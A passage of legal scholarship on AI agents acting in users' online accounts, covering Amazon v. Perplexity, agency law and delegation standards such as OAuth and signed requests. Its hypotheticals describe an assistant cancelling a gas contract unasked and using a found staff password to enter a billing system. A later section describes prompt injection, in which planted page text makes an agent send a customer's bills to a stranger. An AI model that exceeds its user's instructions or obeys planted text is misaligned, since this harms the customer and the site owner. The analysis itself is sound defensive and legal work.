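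With the precedents inconclusive, the panel drew support from the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute against liability. The rule applies in civil suits under the CFAA as well, since the same words define the crime. Even if Amazon's reading was reasonable, Smith wrote, it was new and a long way from the statute's purpose of preventing hacking. It could also expose customers to prosecution for conspiring with Perplexity or aiding it, merely because they had sent an agent shopping. (Making the customer the one who accesses the site creates risks of its own for her if her access is unauthorized.)

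California's statute should have been harder for Perplexity. It covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses or "causes to be accessed" a computer, and it defines access to include causing input to a computer's logical or memory functions. When Perplexity's servers send directions and the customer's browser then sends Amazon a request, Perplexity seems to have helped cause the input. The panel acknowledged that the state definition might be broader, but said the focus remained on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this was the user. That reasoning assumes only one person can cause the access, when a customer who asks for a purchase and a company whose servers supply the next step could both have caused it. This is the weakest passage in the opinion, though Perplexity might have won anyway under *Rimini*, which concerned whether using a forbidden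 method to take data violates the same statute.

The judges were also unpersuaded by Amazon's evidence of harm. Amazon claimed that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the judges found this too abstract. Amazon's expert described various security risks, but only one of his examples involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon. In the judges' view, an injunction would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". *Agentic AI*, a note by the law firm Bristows, suggested that the court might have viewed security differently if the hearing had come after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The court might have taken the general risk more seriously, but an intrusion by one company's agents is weak evidence about another company's shopping assistant.

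EFF welcomed the ruling as correct about both the law and the technology. McCarthy, a lawyer who had called Chesney's decision "a shockingly poor effort", was also pleased, but warned that Perplexity might still face legal trouble.

The panel left a great deal undecided. It ruled on Amazon's likelihood of success at an early stage, so even the question of access remains open between Amazon and Perplexity. It did not say whether Amazon had effectively withdrawn permission, or whether the cost of building tools to block an agent counts as a loss. It also did not need to resolve whether Perplexity knowingly altered its user-agent string to get past Amazon's first block, which the companies still dispute. It expressly put aside tort claims. Most important for other providers, it did not decide whether, on "a different record or new facts", Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that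 counts as entering Amazon's servers.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit on August 18 to reconsider. It argued in part that the panel had failed to defer to the findings of the trial judge, Chesney, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). An appeals court corrects a trial judge's legal errors, but it is supposed to accept the judge's findings of fact unless they are illogical, implausible or without support in the record. Amazon wanted a larger group of the court's judges to review the case so that a decision reached under the wrong standard would not "occupy the field" where there was hardly any other case law, as Mealey's' *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026) put it.

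The strength of this objection depends on whether "Perplexity accesses the account" is a conclusion about the meaning of "access" or a finding of fact. The panel was free to reject a conclusion about meaning, and the companies agreed that Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. Perplexity's degree of control over the Assistant looks much more like a question of fact. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reported that the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported Amazon on this point. The association argued that the panel had not credited evidence of Perplexity's control, and that companies now could not tell when the operator of an agent "answers for what its agent does". But Chesney's order covered whose permission Perplexity had and barely addressed who controlled what, so the panel had few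 findings on control to defer to.

Amazon's broader argument was that owners of secure websites are best placed to guard against the "rogue actions and unintended consequences" of agents, and that the ruling weakened their power to set terms. This argument has some merit, because a shop investigating strange behavior in its accounts can't see the instructions an agent received, and keeping agents out may be the only precaution within its control. It supports giving owners some legal remedy, but it does not show that the provider entered the computer, which the CFAA requires.

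The Ninth Circuit turned Amazon down on September 10 and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The accusation could matter a great deal because the panel's conclusion depended on how the parties and EFF had described the servers.

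By then Amazon had also blocked Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorized agent's continued access violated the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. Amazon made the familiar complaints that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at the launch that anything a user shared went into secure storage, where the agent could use it without seeing it. Constantin observed that Amazon's moves against both companies relied on contract law rather than hacking law. That makes sense now that an appeals court has found Amazon unlikely to prove "access", because a breach of contract does not depend on who accessed the computer in the CFAA's sense.

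### When the browser runs on the provider's servers

Many agents work differently from Comet. Wu notes that when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said the product carried out tasks "using its own virtual computer". With an agent of that kind, the browser runs on the provider's equipment. The customer logs in to the shop through that browser, the shop sends its pages to the provider, and the provider's machine sends back the clicks. The customer's own computer may only show her how the task is going.

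If the browser runs on the provider's servers, the panel's most concrete reason for clearing Perplexity no longer applies, because those servers communicate directly with the shop's. A court could still hold that the customer gains entry, since she chose the shop and gave the order. It could as easily hold that the provider does, and it would then have to decide whether that access was authorized. In the Ninth Circuit, a provider that had ignored a letter like Amazon's would face a serious risk of liability under *Power Ventures*. Two customers with equally valid accounts might order the same kettle from the same shop, and one purchase would involve a possible federal crime by the provider because of where the browser was running.

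The browser's location matters somewhat, because a provider that runs thousands of browsers on its own servers may hold thousands of customers' open sessions in one place. That makes it an attractive target for thieves, and a shop might reasonably object. This risk is a reason to regulate how providers store sessions, but it does little to show who bought the kettle. A rule based on which machine connects to the shop would also reward providers for sending every request through the customer's machine, even if they control each step from their own.

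Eric Goldman, in his comments on McCarthy, places the problem among older disputes about who acts when a machine does something at a customer's request. In the *Cablevision* case, a company offered a video recorder as a remote service, and a copyright owner's claim depended on who made the copies. The court held that the customers did, because they pressed the button. If the same reasoning applied to agents, a server-run agent would be the customer's instrument even though the provider owns all the equipment. But the comparison is imperfect, because a customer who presses "record" has chosen the program to be copied, while one who asks for a good cheap kettle leaves the agent to decide which pages to open and which kettle to buy.

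*Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007) reached a different result, with Ticketmaster winning against RMG on several legal theories. Goldman says the facts remain murky, but he reads them as showing that RMG supplied ticket brokers with software for grabbing scarce tickets and helped them run it, partly by relaying their requests through internet addresses associated with RMG to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. He wonders whether the Perplexity ruling implies that Ticketmaster should have pursued only the brokers, or whether RMG's defeat implies that Amazon should beat Perplexity on some other ground. The two rulings may be consistent if a provider that does enough behind the scenes counts as the one accessing the site. RMG relayed its customers' requests through its own addresses, and according to the panel, Perplexity did not. But Goldman calls the line "undefined and currently invisible",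 and expects inconsistent rulings and high legal costs while courts look for it.

### Whose errand was it?

Wu would look at the provider's relationship to the customer rather than at the machines. He sees two competing views of that relationship in the case. In one, the provider is an extension of the customer, like the browser she already uses, so a court should ask whether the customer may access the computer. In the other, the provider is more like a friend she sends to a shop, who needs permission to come in. Chesney adopted the second view and the Ninth Circuit the first, but neither gave a rule for choosing between them that would work for the next agent.

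Under his rule, if the agent was carrying out the task its user gave it, a court should presume that the provider inherits the user's authorization, wherever the software runs. The website's owner can defeat the presumption by identifying a particular access that served the provider's own ends. The idea comes partly from a rule about employers stated in *Joel v. Morison*, an English case of 1834. A master is responsible for what his servant does while travelling on the master's business, but not when the servant goes off "on a frolic of his own".

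Perplexity easily wins under this test. Chesney herself found that it used customers' data "for the purpose of conducting said user's requested tasks", and nothing in the record suggested that it was pursuing its own project. In Wu's view, the alleged disguise doesn't change the result, because it let the Assistant keep shopping for customers. The test also explains *Power Ventures* without a theory of connections. Power's users had clicked a button to invite their friends, but the invitations were part of a campaign to promote Power, so it is at least arguable whether Power was acting for its users or for itself.

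Wu also argues that a criminal law must give fair warning. Under the alternatives, whether a purchase is a crime depends on which machine runs the software and whether the site has objected, "facts no party can see at the moment of access". This is true of the customer, but the provider knows where its own servers are and has usually read the site's legal objection. The stronger argument against the alternatives is that neither fact has much bearing on whether anyone is breaking in.

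Wu finds support in California's wiretapping law. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal court held that a vendor that recorded communications for one party, and made no independent use of them, was an extension of that party and not an eavesdropper. But as Wu acknowledges in a note, courts have since divided over how to draw that distinction, and some ask what the vendor is capable of doing with the data. Under that test, nearly every agent provider that receives screenshots would need the site's permission, because it could use them for its own business.

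The exception for a provider's own ends is also hard to apply when motives are mixed. Suppose an agent shopping for a kettle opens two hundred unrelated pages in the customer's account to fill the provider's price database. The exception plainly covers those visits, since they had nothing to do with her errand. Now suppose the agent opens only the pages it needs, but the provider keeps the screenshots to train its next model. Wu's language suggests that the exception would cover this too, since he treats any use of the session beyond what the task requires as leaving the errand. Yet the agent opened every page for the customer, and the misuse came afterward. Under *Van Buren*, a bad purpose does not turn permitted access into a violation. The exception fits the statute better if it covers only extra visits and leaves misuse of the data to privacy law.

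The site's owner must show that the agent went outside the user's task, which is difficult in practice because the owner never saw the user's instructions. Wu answers that the owner can examine the requests that reached its servers and obtain the rest from the provider through discovery, the exchange of evidence during a lawsuit. That may be enough for a company like Amazon, but a small shop would have to start an expensive lawsuit before it could find out whether it had a case.

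Even with these problems, the errand test is better than one based on network connections, because it depends on something that matters to the customer and would stay the same if the software changed. It works less well when an agent makes a mistake, as with the electricity customer whose assistant switches her tariff and then, unasked, cancels her gas contract. If the assistant works like Comet, then under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning she accessed her account herself, and she was entitled to cancel. If it finds a staff password and enters the supplier's billing system, the same reasoning, taken literally, makes her the intruder. She would escape liability because she did not intend the intrusion, and the assistant's provider would escape it because the provider never "accessed" anything. The panel would surely want to distinguish that case, but it did not explain how in its opinion.

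Wu's proposal supports two answers about the gas contract. He says the provider's inherited rights cover only the user's task and whatever is necessary or incidental to it, which seems to exclude the cancellation. But he also says that only a provider's pursuit of its own ends can displace the presumption, and a mistaken cancellation doesn't serve those ends. To choose between these answers, a court would have to decide how much a customer authorizes when she asks for a cheaper electricity tariff.

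## How far a user's permission reaches

Agency law has a rule for interpreting instructions like the electricity customer's. It appears in section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American case law that courts often follow although it is not a statute. In this area of law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under her control. The agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words or conduct call for, and also to perform "acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, gives the example of someone who agrees to drive a package across the country. He may buy gasoline at the principal's expense, although she never mentioned it, but the errand gives him no authority to sell a house.

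An agent's authority depends on how he reasonably understands the principal's wishes. If he knows that she uses a word in an unusual way, her meaning governs. Otherwise he must read her words as a reasonable person in his position would, given the context and his duty of loyalty to her. DeMott (2015) explains in *Defining agency and its scope* that an agent has to interpret instructions in light of the principal's wishes at the time he acts. If she changes her mind on Tuesday and tells him, he can't rely on what she said on Monday.

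An agent can therefore have authority to do something the principal never wanted, as long as the agent interpreted the principal's instructions reasonably. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that this is useful for AI because a court can decide whether an act was within an agent's authority even if the principal never specified that act.

### A tool that interprets instructions

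Strictly speaking, though, an AI agent can't exceed its authority, because a program has no legal rights or duties and therefore can't hold authority at all. It is only its user's instrument. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* compares it to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for the states, calls a program that acts without anyone reviewing each step an "electronic agent", but its official commentary describes such a program as a machine and its user's tool. On this view, if the program malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw, agency law treats its user as it would if her fax machine had malfunctioned.

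Not everyone accepts the comparison. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that the Restatement calls programs instrumentalities "at present", which leaves room for a different rule as technology changes, and that it cites only one article in support. Among the scholars Kolt quotes, Scherer argues that agency law already expects agents to use discretion, and even to act against instructions, while Simon Chesterman replies that agency law stops helping at that point. A principal can escape liability for acts beyond her agent's authority because, as *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains, a human agent becomes liable for them, but if the agent is a program, this leaves nobody to sue.

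Kolt uses agency law to think about AI agents but does not propose that courts apply it to them directly. The law's treatment of incomplete instructions applies best to AI agents. Nobody can list everything an agent should avoid, so the law requires the agent to interpret its instructions, sometimes to ask about them, and always to act for the principal's benefit. The usual ways of enforcing these duties work poorly on AI agents, because a program has no salary to lose or reputation to protect.

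A court could instead treat the provider as the user's agent, since a company is a legal person. Wu takes this view, arguing that the provider, not its code, can exceed delegated authority. But agency requires the provider to have agreed to act for the user, under the user's control and with a duty of loyalty, and DeMott wrote in a 2015 chapter that a relationship missing any of these is not agency. Customers of the travel site Priceline claimed that it was their agent and had wrongly kept the difference between their bids for hotel rooms and the lower rates it had found. A federal appeals court held that Priceline was not their agent, and many AI providers may not be their users' agents either. Kolt observes that for-profit companies build the most advanced AI agents, which don't by default show the "single-minded loyalty" that the law expects.

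Section 2.02 is still the best guide to what an instruction covers, regardless of who is responsible for going beyond it, but the part that depends on the agent's beliefs needs adjusting for AI. According to Kolt, what an AI agent "knows" is an open scientific question, so a court can't easily determine what the agent believed its user wanted. The court can instead ask what a reasonable person would have concluded from the same instruction and information. It can do this without a theory of machine understanding, as long as it has a record of both.

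### "Sort out my energy bills"

Suppose the customer, who buys electricity and gas from the same supplier, gives her assistant a vaguer instruction: "Sort out my energy bills." She has said nothing else on the subject.

| What the assistant does | Within the instruction? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opens her bills and past meter readings | Yes | It can't do the task without them |
| Submits a new meter reading to correct an estimated bill | Yes | This is the equivalent of buying gasoline |
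| Moves her to a cheaper tariff that she can leave at any time | Probably | Most people would expect it, and she can reverse it |
| Signs a two-year contract with an exit fee | Doubtful | It may save money, but it commits her to something new |
| Cancels her gas contract | No | She wanted cheaper gas and did not ask to go without it |
| Accepts a refund on terms that drop her complaint about a damaged meter | No | The complaint is a separate matter |
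| Takes out a loan to clear her arrears | No | It replaces one debt with another, owed to a stranger |

An AI agent told to reduce a user's bills could do so by canceling her gas. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on this kind of failure, in which people leave something they care about out of an objective and an AI system pushes the omitted thing to an extreme. Agency law avoids this result because it interprets the principal's objective in light of her situation as well as her words. A reasonable person would infer that the user still wants to heat her home.

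The refund resembles one of Open Casebook's problems. Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books, and the seller, who bullied Paul at school, slips in a clause that would send Paul's claims about the bullying to arbitration. Adam may sign an ordinary purchase agreement, but his authority to buy books doesn't let him waive Paul's right to a trial over the bullying. The problem draws on a real case in which a court held that a tax and estate-planning lawyer had no authority to accept an arbitration agreement in a client's hospital admission form. Assistants will face many such clauses, because many online transactions end with a button marked "I accept". Permission to change the tariff therefore covers accepting terms about the tariff itself, but not waiving unrelated claims.

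The customer's circumstances could change several of these answers. If she had told the assistant that she had replaced her gas boiler with a heat pump, she might have meant for it to cancel the gas. The Restatement counts circumstances of which the agent has notice, and an assistant that has read her email has notice of many of them. Broad access therefore makes it harder to excuse misunderstanding her instructions. An assistant that could see an email about her boiler has less excuse for keeping the gas contract than one that could see only her bills.

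The assistant could also ask her. Kolt notes that a human agent must sometimes seek clarification, though a customer who has to approve every click might as well do the job herself. It seems sensible to require the assistant to ask when a step is hard to undo and there is real doubt about whether her instruction covers it. The two-year contract meets both conditions, and the meter reading meets neither.

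A provider might try to avoid these difficulties by stating in its terms that the customer authorizes anything the assistant does in her accounts. Such a clause could enlarge the assistant's task, but it would not excuse disloyalty if the provider owed her an agent's duties. According to DeMott, people can agree in general terms to the scope of an agent's role, but their consent to conduct that would otherwise betray them must concern a specific act, or a type of act they could reasonably expect. The agent must also disclose the important facts first. If a supplier secretly pays the provider for each new customer, the general clause would not cover switching her to that supplier to earn the commission. She might never find out, because the switch would look like the help she asked for.

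### When an unauthorized act still binds her

The supplier sees only a valid login and a request to cancel, not the message to the assistant. Agency law protects third parties like the supplier through apparent authority. According to Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025), actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, while apparent authority depends on what the third party reasonably believes because of something the principal said or did.

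Two cases in DeMott's essay on cyberspace show how this works. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.*, a record company told its agent to hire singers only if their pay came out of the recitals' revenue. He hired them on the ordinary terms instead, and the company had to honor those terms because the singers had no reason to suspect that his authority was limited. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express*, a man with an email address at Recovery Express ordered old railcars, and his check for more than $115,000 bounced. The court held that the address showed some connection with the company but did not show that he was authorized to buy railcars for it.

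A supplier that sees only the customer's login has a case like the singers'. The customer gave the assistant the means to act as her, and the limits in her message were private. If the supplier doesn't know that an assistant exists, it believes it is dealing with the customer herself, and treating the assistant as her instrument leads to the same result more directly. If the assistant identifies itself, the supplier's position is closer to that of the railcar seller. It knows that she let software into her account, but that doesn't show that she approved everything the software might do there. An unusual or costly request might then call for confirmation. Suppliers that complain about disguised agents could therefore have more to check when agents identify themselves.

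The customer can also approve an act afterward, which lawyers call ratification. If she learns that the assistant signed the two-year contract and decides to keep it, the law treats the contract as authorized from the start. She must know the important facts when she decides and must accept the whole contract, so she can't keep the low rate and reject the exit fee. Keeping the benefits without objecting may count as approval.

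Apparent authority and ratification determine whether the cancellation or the contract binds the user, but they do not give anyone permission to enter the supplier's billing system. The user cannot ratify the use of a staff password, because only the supplier could have permitted it.

### Whether she can pass on her access

All this assumes that the customer may let somebody else use her account. In *Norms of Computer Trespass*, Kerr (2016) defends a rule under which only people acting as an account holder's agents share her right to enter, which protects both the supplier's interests and hers. The supplier requires a password to choose whom to admit, and that choice would have no effect if the customer could admit anyone for any purpose and those people could admit others. But if she could admit no one, she would lose the ordinary help that people get from secretaries and accountants.

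In Kerr's view, a ban on password sharing in the supplier's terms does not affect whether access is authorized. If a user breaks the terms, the supplier has grounds to close her account, but until it does, she may enter for any reason and her agents may enter on her behalf. Once the supplier suspends the account, she has no access left to share. Kerr also regards a login cookie as a temporary password, so a thief who copies one is trespassing even though the website lets him in automatically. By the same logic, an assistant she lets into an open session has the same permission as one she gives her password to.

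The Ninth Circuit gives system owners more control. Under *Power Ventures*, a company can't rely on an account holder's permission once the owner has told it to stay off the system. The customer there can therefore let a provider use her access only until the supplier objects to that provider.

Kerr's rule also has a technical problem that did not matter in 2016. He takes his definition of "agent" from the Restatement, which excludes programs and may exclude most of the companies that run them. Applied literally, the rule would make any provider that accessed a customer's account a trespasser, even if it followed her instructions faithfully. The reasons for the rule don't require this. A provider acting on the customer's instructions threatens the supplier's choice of customers no more than a secretary does, whether or not it owes her the full loyalty of a legal agent. And if the program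 is only a tool the customer uses, she is accessing the account herself and has not given anyone else access.

The assistant may in turn share her access, for example by sending her login to a tariff-comparison service. Under the Restatement, an agent needs authority to appoint a subagent. Splitting the work among several programs run by the same provider is probably incidental to the task. Giving her password to another company is harder to justify, because she chose to trust the provider with it and may never have heard of the other company.

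### Exceeding the instruction and exceeding authorized access

An agent that goes beyond its user's instructions should still count as authorized by the system owner, unless it enters an area the user could not have entered herself. Exceeding the user's instructions is easy to confuse with lacking the owner's authorization because both involve doing something without permission.

In Case 4, the assistant finds a staff password and uses it to enter the billing system. Under the gates-up-or-down test, that system is closed to customers, and so to anyone relying on a customer's access. The entry would still have been unauthorized if the customer had told the assistant to use any password it could find, because she had no access to the billing system to give.

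In Case 3, the assistant cancels the user's gas contract without being asked. The user can open the relevant page and may use it to end her contract. On the simplest reading of *Van Buren*, software using her account may do the same. The only restriction was in her own message, which the supplier had no part in writing and which is not a gate in the supplier's computer.

A loyalty test could make the access unauthorized in both cases. In *Citrin*, an employee's authorization ended when he turned against his employer, which also owned the computer. A provider is connected to the supplier's computer only through the customer, so a court could stretch that reasoning and hold that betraying the customer ends the provider's permission to use the computer. But the test requires disloyalty, and a mistake isn't disloyal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006)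 sets out the duty to act loyally and the duty to stay within actual authority in separate sections, and an agent who honestly misreads an instruction may break only the second. To find an innocent cancellation unauthorized, the court would have to hold that any step beyond the instruction ends the permission. Kerr's rule is closer to this, since it makes access outside the agency relationship unauthorized.

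That answer would cause several problems. Whether the provider had violated a federal statute would depend on a private message that reasonable people could disagree about, as they might over the two-year contract. It could also depend on what the customer thought the next morning. If her later approval counted as ratification, it would erase an offense that had already happened, and if it didn't, the provider could be liable for access that everyone involved was happy with. The right to sue might also go to the wrong party. The supplier could sue if it spent $5,000 investigating, while the customer, who has no heating, would probably not have the kind of loss that the CFAA covers.

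Kerr would limit criminal liability through the requirement of intent. In his example, Ann gives Bob her Netflix password and tells him to feel free to use it. Even if some of Bob's viewing falls outside what Ann had in mind, he commits no crime unless he knows, or hopes, that it does. For the same reason, a provider that did not know its assistant would cancel the gas would usually commit no crime. But the provider's defense would then depend on its state of mind, and it is simpler to object that nobody broke into anything.

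The gates test can also excuse deliberate abuse. Suppose a provider keeps a customer's login after finishing her task and uses it a month later to copy her bills for a marketing database. The password still works, so on a strict reading the gate is open. Yet the provider resembles the employee in Kerr's house-key example, drawn from the case *Douglas v. Humble Oil*. It would be strange if the CFAA did not cover the digital equivalent of that employee's trespass.

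The old rule about frolics helps here. An employee who takes a longer route on an errand is only making a detour and is still doing his employer's work. Under the Restatement, he leaves the scope of his employment when he goes off to do something he does not intend "to serve any purpose of the employer". Courts use this test to decide when employers must pay for their employees' wrongs, and it covers some acts that employees have no actual authority to do. For example, a delivery driver who speeds is still within the scope of his employment because he is making a delivery, even though he has no authority to speed.

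Wu's errand test seemed to give two answers about the gas contract because it draws on both boundaries, actual authority and frolic. The cancellation fell outside actual authority, but it was not a frolic because it was a bungled attempt at the customer's errand. The frolic boundary is better for the CFAA because it leaves mistakes to contract and negligence law but still covers the provider that comes back for the customer's bills. That provider has no login of its own and is no longer acting for the customer whose login it uses. Treating its access as unauthorized is therefore consistent with *Van Buren*, where the defendant had his own login.

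DeMott rejects the comparison between a malfunctioning program and an employee on a frolic. That is fair to say of the program, since a fax machine has no business of its own to pursue. But the provider does, so the frolic test can be applied to the provider's purposes. The test would not settle every case. Kolt describes limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue something like self-interest, and an agent might someday use a customer's account for an end that neither she nor the provider chose. If the agent stayed within the pages her account opens, there would be no unauthorized access under the gates test, and the provider would not have been pursuing a purpose of its own. Any remedy would have to come from a rule about how carefully the provider built and supervised the agent.

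### Instructions planted in a page

An agent sometimes follows instructions that a stranger has put in a web page or an email, a problem known as prompt injection. Suppose the assistant is comparing tariffs and opens a page where someone has planted an instruction to send him the customer's bills, and the assistant sends them.

A user who asks an assistant to read a page does not authorize it to follow instructions on that page, because actual authority comes only from what the principal communicates. If she tells it to follow the steps on her supplier's help page, she adopts those steps as her own, but only the sort of steps a reasonable person would expect to find there.

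It is harder to say who accessed the account. Khanna argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions* (Cornell Policy Review) that the CFAA may not cover such attacks at all. The attacker writes only on his own page and never passes a gate, while the assistant uses valid credentials at each gate and can't have the intent that the statute requires. On a strict reading of *Van Buren*, nobody has exceeded authorized access even when the attack succeeds.

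This gap is probably smaller than it looks. If programs are the instruments of the people who use them, the attacker was using the customer's assistant when it sent him her bills, and he had no permission to be in her account. Kerr's examples support this view. A person who adds database commands to a web request so that the server runs them is an intruder, even though he has only typed into a browser. A general federal criminal provision, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), also punishes anyone who willfully causes an act that would be a crime if he did it himself. A prosecutor could use it without showing that the attacker's own computer contacted the supplier's.

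The *Perplexity* ruling, however, makes it harder to treat an attacker who plants text on a page as gaining unauthorized access. The Ninth Circuit held that sending instructions to the Assistant did not by itself amount to entering Amazon's computers, and the attacker also only sends instructions. To reach a different result, a court would have to rely on the fact that the customer never asked for the attacker's help, which is unrelated to the network connections that the panel relied on.

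Another CFAA offense doesn't depend on who gained access. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) punishes anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorization. Khanna doubts that ordinary sentences qualify, though the word "information" seems broad enough to include them. It is less clear whether the attacker causes the damage when an AI agent must first act on his text. The offense probably wouldn't cover the stolen bills anyway, since copying a document doesn't normally damage the computer that holds it.

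Khanna proposes amending the definition of "exceeds authorized access" to include cases where someone compels an authorized system to act outside its user's objectives. The amendment would establish that something unauthorized had happened but not who did it, since the system is not a person and neither the customer nor the provider intended the result. Congress could more simply provide that a person who causes someone else's software to enter an account without the account holder's permission has accessed the account himself.

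## Recording an agent's permission in tokens, signatures and standards

Much of the difficulty in the electricity customer's case arises because a valid login doesn't show her supplier who is using it or what she asked for. If she and the supplier record those facts when she delegates the task, the supplier can check them before acting, and a court can read them afterward.

Many websites already use the OAuth 2.0 standard to issue delegated tokens, which record some of what a user has permitted. For example, a calendar app can use OAuth to read a person's airline bookings. Engineers are now extending OAuth to AI agents, and two bills in Congress would build on such records.

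### One request, step by step

Suppose the customer asks her assistant to move her to the cheapest tariff, and her supplier supports OAuth. The assistant sends her to the supplier's page to sign in, so the assistant never receives her password. At this point the supplier knows only that someone with her password has signed in.

The page then lists the permissions the assistant requests, which OAuth calls scopes. She agrees to "read bills" and "change tariff" but declines "end contracts". The supplier issues an access token, a string of characters that the assistant attaches to each later request. The supplier now has a dated record that someone using her login approved two kinds of action for this software, but the record doesn't show which tariff she had in mind.

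Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it, so a thief who copies one gets all the access its scopes allow. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested a token that works only with a secret key held by the agent. The system responded correctly in all eight test cases, including one in which a thief had the token but not the key.

The assistant next has to show what it is and whom it acts for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens for this. An ID token identifies the user, and an agent-ID token describes the software. A delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and authorizes the agent to act for her. It can include an expiry date, a summary of the task, limits on what the agent may do, and an address where the supplier can check whether she has withdrawn her permission. Her signature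 proves that someone with her signing key approved the text, but not that she read it carefully or that the assistant's next request fits it.

The supplier can now accept the request, narrow it or refuse it. It might let the assistant compare tariffs but ask the customer to confirm a two-year contract herself. If the assistant tries to end her gas contract, the server refuses because the token's scope doesn't cover that. This is a more convincing gate than Amazon's block on Perplexity's software, since it checks a credential that the supplier issued to the agent. The case is harder if the assistant then cancels the gas through her logged-in browser. Her session gives access to that page, so the gate is open on a literal reading of *Van Buren*, even though the supplier has just refused to let the same software end the same contract.

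An agent that works in her browser from the start leaves the supplier with much less to go on.

| What the supplier can tell | Agent in her logged-in browser | Agent with a scoped token | Agent with a scoped token, a signed request and a delegation token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose account it is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether software is acting | Only from clues such as traffic patterns | Yes | Yes |
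| Which provider runs it | No, unless the agent identifies itself | The name it registered under | Yes, if the supplier recognizes the provider's key |
| What it may do | Whatever she may do | The kinds of action she approved | Those kinds of action, within any limits she signed |
| What she asked for | No | No | Only if the delegation token includes it |
| How to shut out the agent but not her | Difficult | Cancel the token | Cancel the token or block the key |

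An agent can use a browser on any site with a login, but scopes exist only where the system owner has built them. An owner that dislikes agents has little reason to build them. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that even where OAuth is available, using it unchanged leads agents to reuse the user's own token or hold broad permanent keys, and both make it hard to tell afterward who did what.

The records would also change some of the results under agency law. South and colleagues expect suppliers to rely less on apparent authority once they can check actual authority. A supplier that could have checked a delegation token but didn't would therefore seem to have a weaker claim that it reasonably believed the assistant could cancel the gas. South and colleagues also point to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted. Under the act, if two parties agree on a security procedure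 and one of them skips it, the other may be able to undo an error that the procedure would have caught. A customer might get her gas contract back that way if her supplier had agreed to check delegation tokens and didn't. But if she had signed a token that allowed cancellations, it would count against her.

This becomes harder when one agent passes work to another. If the assistant hands the task to a tariff-comparison agent, which uses a third agent to fill in forms, the supplier needs to trace the last request back to the customer. *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that lets every server along the chain do so. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) points out that a permitted request can also return something new that the original permission didn't mention. For example, a tariff switch might create a second online account, and the first token doesn't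 establish whether the assistant may use it.

### Signing the request

A delegation token is of little use if the supplier can't tell whether the software presenting it is what it claims to be. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, supplements the easily copied user-agent string with a signature. In the current version, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the agent's provider publishes a public key at a web address, and its software signs each request with the matching private key. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature.

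A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the message. According to Meunier and Major, it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorized the request. The draft expressly excludes delegation. A minimal signature covers only the name of the website, so anyone who intercepts it can reuse it on any page of the site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Providers can sign more than the minimum. In an example from Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures*, OpenAI's signature also covers the page and the type of request.

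Large companies have begun to use the system. CHEQ, a security company, reports that OpenAI signs ChatGPT agent's requests, that Shopify announced signing in May 2026, and that Google began signing its crawlers' requests in June. Amazon's own cloud business added support to its firewall in November 2025, and AWS (2025) announced that the firewall would automatically allow verified agents. But signing is voluntary, so a website can't assume that an unsigned visitor is human. *FP-Agent* (2026) notes that some browsing agents don't identify themselves and look like ordinary Chromium browsers, such as Chrome.

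Signing may also weaken a provider's legal position. Perplexity won its appeal partly because no Perplexity machine connected to Amazon's. Putting its own signature on every request doesn't give a provider any more control over the agent, but a system owner would surely cite the signatures as evidence that the provider was the one accessing its computers.

Signing also carries a commercial risk for agent providers, because a website owner can more reliably block an agent that it can identify. That risk is behind the dispute over Perplexity's disguised shopping assistant. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) treats declaring oneself an agent as a liability until agents can prove what they are. Proof protects an honest provider from impostors who use its name, but a website owner can still block the provider's agent. Companies between the agent and the website also influence access.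 Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a category of "signed agents", which act for end users and must comply with Cloudflare's policy to be included.

### Scopes are coarser than instructions

Suppose a customer tells her agent to transfer $100 to Bob. Her bank can ask whether the agent may make transfers, and she must say yes or abandon the task. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond OAuth* that the bank never learns that she specified $100 and Bob. In their simulation, ordinary OAuth scopes allowed every request that kept the same kind of action but changed the amount or the recipient. An agent that follows instructions planted in a web page can therefore empty an account with a valid token.

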